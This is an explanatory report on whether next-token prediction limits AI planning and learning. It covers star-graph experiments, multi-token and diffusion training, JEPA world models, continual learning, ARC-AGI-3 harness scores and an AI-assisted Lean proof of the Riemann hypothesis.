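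Once the model has learned this rule, it needs to trace the path back from the goal only to choose 5 over 3. The model learns very little from that single token, because tracing the path takes several steps in a row and one wrong step usually makes the result wrong, so training can't reward partial progress. If there were ten possible operations for each of four steps, training would have to find the right one of 10,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this search grows exponentially with the length of the path.

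### What the models learned

They used a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of paths the models got entirely right. Arm lengths include the centre node.

| Graph | Guessing an arm | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, answer hidden in training | GPT-2 Large, path written backwards |
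|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 points | 50 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, neither architecture did better than guessing. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models the first step along a random arm. The models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the 20-arm graphs.

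For the "answer hidden" column, the researchers replaced the correct earlier tokens with dummy tokens during training. GPT-2 Large then had to predict the whole path from the graph alone, so the shortcut no longer worked. The model learned the later points first, which suggests it had found the backward solution. But models are harder to train this way. Mamba scored zero on every graph, and the small transformer solved only the easiest one.

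Writing the path backwards worked much better because each point then determines the next. Mamba also scored above 96% on reversed paths for all but the 20-arm graphs. So both architectures can follow the connections, but they failed to learn to work out the whole path before writing its first step.

### Why error correction isn't enough

This failure would remain even if errors never compounded, because it comes from choosing the wrong first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the small transformer the correct first step, it almost always completed the path correctly, even on arms of 40 points.

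They go further and say that no outside program that checks answers and makes the model backtrack could recover a plan the model hasn't learned. That is too strong for their own task, because a program could reject any path that misses the goal and have the model try another arm, which would solve a two-arm graph in at most two attempts. But the program would make up for the missing plan by trial and error, and with ten five-way choices in a row, there would be almost ten million paths to try.

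The result doesn't contradict Malach's theorem, which requires the training text to include the intermediate steps before the answer. Here the useful steps are the path in reverse, and the text doesn't include them before the first choice.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same thing happens with fiction. A writer may plan a twist before writing the opening, but a model learns to predict the twist from text that already includes the opening. It might therefore learn to make the twist follow from earlier events without learning to plan those events around the twist. Anthropic's study of rhymes shows that a language model can learn at least some planning, over one line of verse.

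### Small changes that make the task learnable

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues reproduced the failure in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). Other researchers have since found ways to avoid it while still using next-token prediction.

Frydenlund had already shown that a transformer's parameters can in principle be set to solve the task. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he trained small transformers to solve it on small graphs, using ordinary teacher forcing and minor changes to the training examples. The changes that worked included hiding some of the earlier tokens, using arms of different lengths, and picking the goal from anywhere along an arm. With the last method, the goal is sometimes only two steps away, so the model can learn a short version of the search and then extend it.

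Some of these changes leave the shortcut available, so Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut alone doesn't make the task unlearnable. The model also needs easier versions of the task to learn from. He considers the original claim about next-token prediction unfounded, or at least extremely limited. But none of his methods kept working as the graphs grew, and he only tested graphs with at most five arms.

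In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got near-perfect results on most graphs without changing the task. They trained models on up to 50 million different examples, 250 times as many as in the original experiment. The models learned to predict the description of the graph as well as the path, much as models in pretraining learn to predict all of a text. Models trained to predict only the path failed even with 50 million examples. Models can therefore learn the task through next-token prediction, but very inefficiently, and the number of examples they need rises rapidly with the size of the graph.

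### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict the next few tokens at once from each position, without seeing the ones in between. The loss averages over all of them. After training, the model can still write one token at a time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on a star graph with two arms of five points, regardless of the amount of training data. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. They also analysed a smaller version of the task, in which the extra token is the goal. Predicting it trains the network's first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then trace the path back from it.

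Multi-token prediction also helped when the shortcut wasn't available. Huang and colleagues used graphs that branch at every step, so the previous point never determines the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn these graphs, but they usually needed more data or had to be larger. On 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, in which the model combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

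Multi-token prediction doesn't always work, however. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports a star graph that neither the standard method nor DeepSeek's version could solve. The paper's own method, which trains a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens, solved it and also improved results on ordinary language benchmarks for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

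Other researchers train a model to predict its own future internal state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way solved nearly 100% of paths on every star graph tested, while multi-token prediction failed on some and made the model worse at predicting the immediate next token. Bachmann has also continued this work at Apple. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues have the model run several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token, and they report large gains on mazes and Sudoku.

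### Text diffusion

Text diffusion gives up the fixed left-to-right order. During training, the model predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write, it starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in whatever order is easiest.

Trainin and colleagues found that diffusion models learned the star graph from far fewer examples than autoregressive models. The diffusion models filled in the path backwards from the goal, so they never had to make the difficult first choice. When asked for only the first step, the diffusion models needed about as many examples as the autoregressive models. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found a shortcut of their own and hadn't learned to look ahead.

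The advantage also depends on filling in only a few points per round. On a graph with two arms of 20 points, a model that filled in one or two points per round got over 99% of them right. It got 76% right with four per round and 36% with eight.

Trainin and colleagues also compared full-sized language models. Google's DiffusionGemma, which is derived from the autoregressive Gemma 4, beat Gemma 4 on Countdown and Sudoku. It did much worse at planning trips, largely because it didn't write its answers in the format the scoring program required. The models differed in size and training, so this is only modest evidence that diffusion itself made the difference.

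### Does the failure appear in large models?

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they said it was unclear whether the failure would affect ordinary text generation. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) have since tested much larger models on the star graph. They trained each model on arms of a single length and asked it for only the first step, with no written reasoning. They counted a model as successful if it did reliably better than chance.

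| Model | Most steps it could look ahead |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in its prompt, with reasoning turned off | 7 |

This is a very small improvement for such a large increase in scale. The main difficulty is discovering the method. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could manage up to eight. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard graphs could look ahead at least 15 steps.

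The difficulty disappeared when the researchers trained models to write out the backward search before answering. These models solved 20-step graphs, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

So the star graph shows a weakness in large models, but mainly when they have to answer immediately. Reasoning models can write out the search before answering, and reinforcement learning can encourage this if there is a way to check the final answer. The weakness is more likely to matter where the planning is missing from the training text and nobody can reliably grade the result, as in writing a well-plotted novel.

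As far as is publicly known, no frontier system has dropped next-token pretraining. Trainin and colleagues still describe autoregressive modelling as the standard for large language models. DeepSeek-V3 used multi-token prediction, but the next token remained one of its targets. A leading company is working on an alternative with DiffusionGemma, though it built that model from an autoregressive one. OpenAI was still judging its base models by their next-token loss in November 2026. Companies publish few details of how they train their best models, so one could have changed its objective without announcing it.

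## What text and fixed weights may leave out

A system that can plan ahead and correct its own mistakes might still lack something that no amount of text could teach it. LeCun thinks language models learn too little about the physical world. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks they have no goals and get no feedback from the world. Sutskever thinks they generalise far worse than people do. All three have founded companies that are trying other approaches, so each has a financial interest in being right.

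### Why LeCun wants to predict less

The Decoder reports that LeCun, in his debate with Brown, argued that prediction works for text because there are a finite number of tokens, but fails for video because nobody can list everything a camera might show next. If a ball rolls across a lawn, for example, its path is easy to predict, but the position of each blade of grass isn't. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the grass. LeCun says 20 years of such attempts have failed to produce an understanding of physics. He wants systems to predict an abstract description of the scene, which would include the ball and leave out the grass.

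This argument doesn't count against predicting text, because text consists of items from a finite list. For the argument to apply to language models, LeCun needs a further premise, that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. He compares a large model's training text, about 30 trillion words, with what a four-year-old has seen. He estimates that each is about 10¹⁴ bytes, but the child has learned that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden.

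The comparison is less reliable than it looks. At the rate The Decoder gives for the optic nerve, 20 megabytes a second, a child awake for twelve hours a day would take in more than 10¹⁵ bytes in four years, over ten times LeCun's total. Much of that input repeats views of the same few rooms. Children born blind receive none of this visual input and still become generally intelligent, although they do touch things and move around.

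LeCun's stronger evidence is that no robot could clear a dinner table, which most children can do. But robots also have clumsy hands and too little training data, so predicting the wrong thing can't be the only cause of the failure. Language models also learn something about the world from prediction alone, as the Othello and orbit experiments showed.

### How JEPA works

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version that they built with LeCun at Meta. It learns from video in five steps:

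1. Software cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these numbers and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the numbers for the hidden blocks.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct numbers.
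5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted and correct numbers.

The model never reproduces pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But if it produced the same numbers for every clip, the predictions would be perfect and the model would be useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. A next-token predictor can't fail this way because its targets are the actual next tokens in the text. To prevent collapse, Assran and colleagues set the second copy's parameters to a running average of the first encoder's, and never adjust them directly to reduce the error.

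According to the survey *World Models* (2026), this kind of training has needed substantially less computation than reconstructing the hidden parts of an image. It also benefits from scale. Assran and colleagues trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of video. More videos, a larger model, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. A million hours is nearly sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so JEPA hasn't matched a child's efficiency with data either.

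### A robot arm that plans

To control a robot, the model also has to predict what an action will do. Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's position in each frame. It learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from the earlier frames and the arm's movement.

The researchers then gave it a photograph of the result they wanted. Software sampled 800 possible movements, predicted the outcome of each, and kept those whose predictions were closest to the encoded photograph. It then sampled more movements similar to those. After ten rounds, the arm made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the process started again.

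They compared the system with Octo, which imitates recorded demonstrations, and with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with ten attempts per task in each lab. None of the training videos came from either lab.

| Task | Octo, two labs | V-JEPA 2, two labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
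| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

The comparison with Cosmos comes closest to testing LeCun's claim. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds. This is good evidence that abstract predictions make planning much faster. It is weaker evidence that a video generator can't learn the same physics, because Cosmos tried only 80 movements per round and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

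V-JEPA 2 also had a lot of help from the researchers, who supplied photographs of two intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks and tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Its predictions got worse the further ahead they went, because it predicts one frame at a time from its own earlier predictions. LeCun's complaint that errors build up in language models therefore applies to this system too.

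### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that it had no product or research result of its own yet. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The closest thing to a result was VL-JEPA, a model for images and language that LeCun and some future AMI staff had published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while needing about a third as many decoding operations.

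A proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero followed in May, described in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). It shows that under certain conditions a newer version, LeJEPA, recovers the hidden quantities behind what a camera sees, such as an object's position and velocity, instead of learning a shortcut. The orbit models in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues failed to do this.

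The conditions are demanding, since the hidden quantities have to follow a bell curve and the training data has to cover the possible situations evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, a model trained on evenly spread positions recovered the joint angles with a fit of about 0.95 out of 1. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the fit never exceeded 0.5. This is a difficulty for LeCun's programme, because a useful agent spends most of its time pursuing goals and would collect data of the second kind. Tech Times also reports that current world models proved brittle on a benchmark the group presented in a second paper.

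*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July. In September Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", but he wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

World Labs, a competitor, is pursuing the approach that LeCun rejects. The model in its *Atlas* (2026) generates images and up to a minute of video, and the company says it keeps improving with more training compute. It also says Atlas beats specialised models at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions. If independent tests confirm this, predicting what a camera will see teaches a model more about space than LeCun thinks. But a model can produce convincing video without being able to choose a robot's next movement, and V-JEPA 2's advantage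 was in planning.

### A predictor without a goal

Sutton's objection, which he set out in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), would apply even to a model that had seen every video in the world. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he says predicting the next token isn't a goal because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. A language model learns what a person said in some situation, while an animal learns what happened after it acted. When the model answers a user, nothing in the set-up defines the right answer, and an unexpected reply from the user doesn't change the model's parameters. He concludes that pretraining doesn't even provide a good starting point, since knowledge has to be something the learner can check.

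Patel replied that a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that it has a goal in some sense, but said that mathematics is mostly computation with known rules, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned from experience.

Software falls between the two. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to repair programs. The model edits the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and it earns a reward if the program passes its tests. The reward gives it a goal in Sutton's sense and a definition of success. The model also encounters consequences it couldn't have worked out in advance, such as the behaviour of a badly documented library. Sutton's description therefore fits a base model well, but not this model during training.

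Part of Sutton's objection still applies, because the reward doesn't directly train the model to predict what the computer will do in response to its actions. Sutton considers such prediction a separate and much richer source of learning than reward. People also have to build the environments. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams that do this, and that they may unintentionally model the environments on the benchmarks they want to do well on.

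Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who co-founded Oak Lab with him, argues that this limits what the models can learn. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He says experts would have to understand the problem before they could simulate it. The interviewer responds that some self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replies that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator when it didn't match the road, and that an agent should learn to do this for itself.

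Long tasks are also difficult because a model that gets only a final grade learns nothing until the end. Sutton's remedy is a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. If a chess program's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% after it captures a piece, training can reinforce that move immediately. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says models could learn the same things without them, only more slowly.

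Sutton's other argument comes from history. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* observed that methods built on human knowledge keep losing to general methods that use more computation. The self-taught AlphaZero, for example, surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that started from human games. Sutton expects agents that learn from experience to overtake language models in the same way. But AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules were known and the games were easy to simulate, which isn't true of running a hospital. Sutton also accepts that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later. His objection is that in practice they have become too attached to the human knowledge. He is therefore predicting how researchers will behave, which doesn't settle what language models can become.

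Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no example of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be one. V-JEPA 2's robot arm is a counterexample, as is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to plan in board games without being told the rules. Javed makes the more careful claim that these systems predict the next moment, while people plan in larger units they have worked out for themselves, such as taking a flight to another city.

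### Learning from less

Sutskever's objection is that models learn less than people do from what they see. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He was puzzled that such a model could still score so well on hard tests.

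Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

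Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 160 million words by the age of 15, and LeCun's 30 trillion is roughly 180,000 times as many. Transformer makes a similar comparison for driving: its writer qualified for a licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. But Waymo's system isn't a language model, and JEPA also needed a million hours of video. So the inefficiency seems to come from how people train neural networks in general, and it isn't evidence against next-token prediction in particular.

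One reply is that people don't start from nothing. Vision and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and a teenager who starts driving has been recognising cars since early childhood. Sutskever accepts this explanation for driving, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a programmer may be reusing older abilities, such as language or keeping track of other people's intentions.

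Another reply is that inefficient learning can still succeed. According to Transformer's article, language models might reach AGI, with enough data, before any alternative is ready. Because a company can train a model once and copy it millions of times, it can justify giving the model far more practice than any person gets. This works best for skills that many customers want, and much less well for a job that exists in only one office.

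Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says that research now matters most again. He doesn't think that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He also points out that new ideas don't always need the biggest computers, since the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips. The Decoder reports that, after some people took him to mean that progress was about to stop, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He told Patel that he had ideas about what was missing but couldn't discuss them.

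### Learning on the job

Sutskever also thinks the usual idea of AGI is the wrong goal, since no person starts out able to do every job. He imagines an AI more like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Today's models, by contrast, are released with a great deal of knowledge, but their parameters, or weights, normally stay the same however long a customer uses them.

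Sutton and Javed think no amount of preparation can make up for this, because the world is always far more complicated than the mind trying to understand it. Nobody can put a particular client's habits into the training data in advance, so a worker has to learn them on the job.

The usual answer is that models already learn within a conversation, from examples in the prompt and from their own failed attempts. Patel put this to Sutton, who replied that the model itself hadn't changed. That hardly matters for a short job, as long as the work gets done. Over a longer period, the prompt can fill up. At 1.4 tokens per word, a person who takes in 30,000 words a day would fill a million-token prompt in about three and a half weeks.

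Memory tools extend this by saving notes and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preference for short reports, but less well for skills that nobody can put into words. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. Written instructions couldn't replace that practice. It isn't clear how much office work requires this kind of practice, and a lot of it may only require facts that a model could look up.

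The most direct answer is to update the weights while people are using the model. Javed says that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, does this with its autocomplete model, Tab, and its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects data from many users and updates the shared model in batches. A commercial model can therefore keep learning after release, but each customer gets the average of what everyone has taught it. Javed wants a model that he can teach something specific without competing with 100,000 other people. His account of Cursor is second-hand, and he founded a company that promotes a different method.

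Catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a model already knew, makes it harder to update a model on one person's data. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. The first is to give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. The second is continual backprop, which he and his colleagues published in Nature. Ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually loses that variety, so continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training determines which are useful.

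Oak Lab hopes to combine the two methods within a couple of years. Javed says they could work for language models, but developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the learning speeds must be learned along with everything else. That would be very expensive. Neither he nor Sutton described a large language model trained this way.

### What a rival would have to show

For a fair comparison, researchers could give a rival system and a leading language model the same unfamiliar job, the same few hundred hours of experience and the same amount of compute. The language model should be allowed to use long prompts, saved notes and weight updates. The researchers would then measure how quickly each system improved, whether it kept its old skills and how well it handled a related job it hadn't practised. If the rival learned about as fast as a person and the language model didn't,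 and larger language models failed to narrow the gap, that would be strong evidence that language models lack something essential.

LeCun's claim needs a narrower test that trains an abstract predictor and a video generator on the same footage, then has each plan long tasks without photographs of the intermediate stages. Supporting Sutton's claim would take an agent that starts without human text and overtakes language models in a field where nobody can write down the rules. None of the three companies appears to have published anything like either test.

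Even a clear win over the language model would not show which part of the model was at fault. Continual backprop changes how a network updates its weights, and developers could use it to train a next-token predictor. If that closed the gap, the original model would have fallen short because it stopped learning, and predicting text could remain the foundation.

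## Which standards of general intelligence have been met

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever think today's models lack something essential, but other prominent people say AI has already reached general intelligence. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A few days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

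Huang had used a very loose definition earlier in the year. R&D World reports that he counted an agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Three stricter definitions are specific enough to compare with evidence:

- OpenAI's charter, from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
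- François Chollet, the researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
- The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in nearly every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

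A system that can't drive a car could still count as AGI under FRI's definition, but not under Chollet's if taken literally. Whether it counts under the charter would depend on how much of the economy's work is physical.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

In the first ARC-AGI tasks, which Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after a change, such as filling in every enclosed area. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-4o got about 5% of these tasks right in 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 76% that December. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%.

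A program can do well on ARC's grid puzzles without broad ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining. Other entrants used refinement loops, in which a program drafts a solution to one task, gets feedback and improves the draft.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the grids with turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, find out how the game works and infer the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

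The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, as well as on how many games the player solves. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Early models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% and that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

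### Why Astra has two scores

The set-ups differ in what information is kept between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises the history when the game gets long.

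In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was losing all its private reasoning after each move, and that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again before every move, using only a few notes and a partial list of past moves. When the harness retained its reasoning and used summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

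ARC Prize ran Astra in both set-ups, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times the score of Sol, a model released the same year.

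ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and a shared harness is the better way to compare companies. But the adapter's score seems more relevant to whether a system learns as well as people do, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapter manages memory and gives the model no information about how any game works.

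Harnesses can also greatly improve the scores of earlier models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a self-reported score of 100% on the public games, which anyone can use for practice. That score was reported in July, before Astra's release. Tycho keeps one growing conversation per game and can use a second component to build a working model of the rules.

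With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could solve the games. Astra also wrote down objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up as it played. These results are strong evidence that such systems can build a model of a new environment and plan with it, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

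Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but it cost more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be about $188 per game even if the test had a hundred games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra has matched people on ARC-AGI-3, the best available test of Chollet's definition, but it hasn't met the definition itself, which covers every skill that people can learn. ARC-AGI-3 only tests small games with predictable rules and clear goals. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Developers can also build practice games in the style of the public ones, which would make the hidden games more familiar to a model than they were to the human testers.

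### Mathematics beyond the experts

FRI's definition is about professional skill, where AI's strongest results are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI later corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set to 43. Astra scored 97.6% on this version, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. The faults may have lowered the first score, but not by enough to explain the difference.

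Open problems are a harder test than those problems because no one knows the answers. The most famous open problem in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Riemann proposed that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

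On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

No one could read a proof of that length to check it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, tests each step against basic logical axioms. A proof can pass this test and still prove the wrong thing, for example if the author has stated the hypothesis incorrectly at the top of the file. The day after the announcement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified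 the proof after checking four things:

1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some written by outsiders in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

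The fourth check also guards against bugs in Lean, since separate programs are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score a company reports for its own model.

A result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was less certain. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper the same day claiming that, under these equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Williams describes the result as stronger than the one OpenAI released in September. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

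### How far the Riemann proof counts

Alpöge and Claude worked together on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps. He said he wasn't yet expert in those parts and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". So Claude did work that a professional mathematician couldn't, but the proof doesn't show whether it could have found the approach by itself. That matters most for the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires a highly autonomous system.

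According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so the result is little evidence of what customers could do at the time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found the proof slightly unsatisfying and noted that no human fully understands it yet.

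Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much broader conclusion, that the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance, more than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Because the problem was chosen beforehand, it's harder for critics to argue that AI is just solving famous problems that happen to suit it.

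Much professional work doesn't meet his condition. A Lean checker can reject thousands of bad attempts without error, which makes it ideal for reinforcement learning and long searches. No equivalent exists for a marketing plan or a child's therapy. Checking an idea for a better AI is possible, but it can take an expensive training run. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of superhuman results in one occupation, while FRI's definition requires expert performance in nearly all of them.

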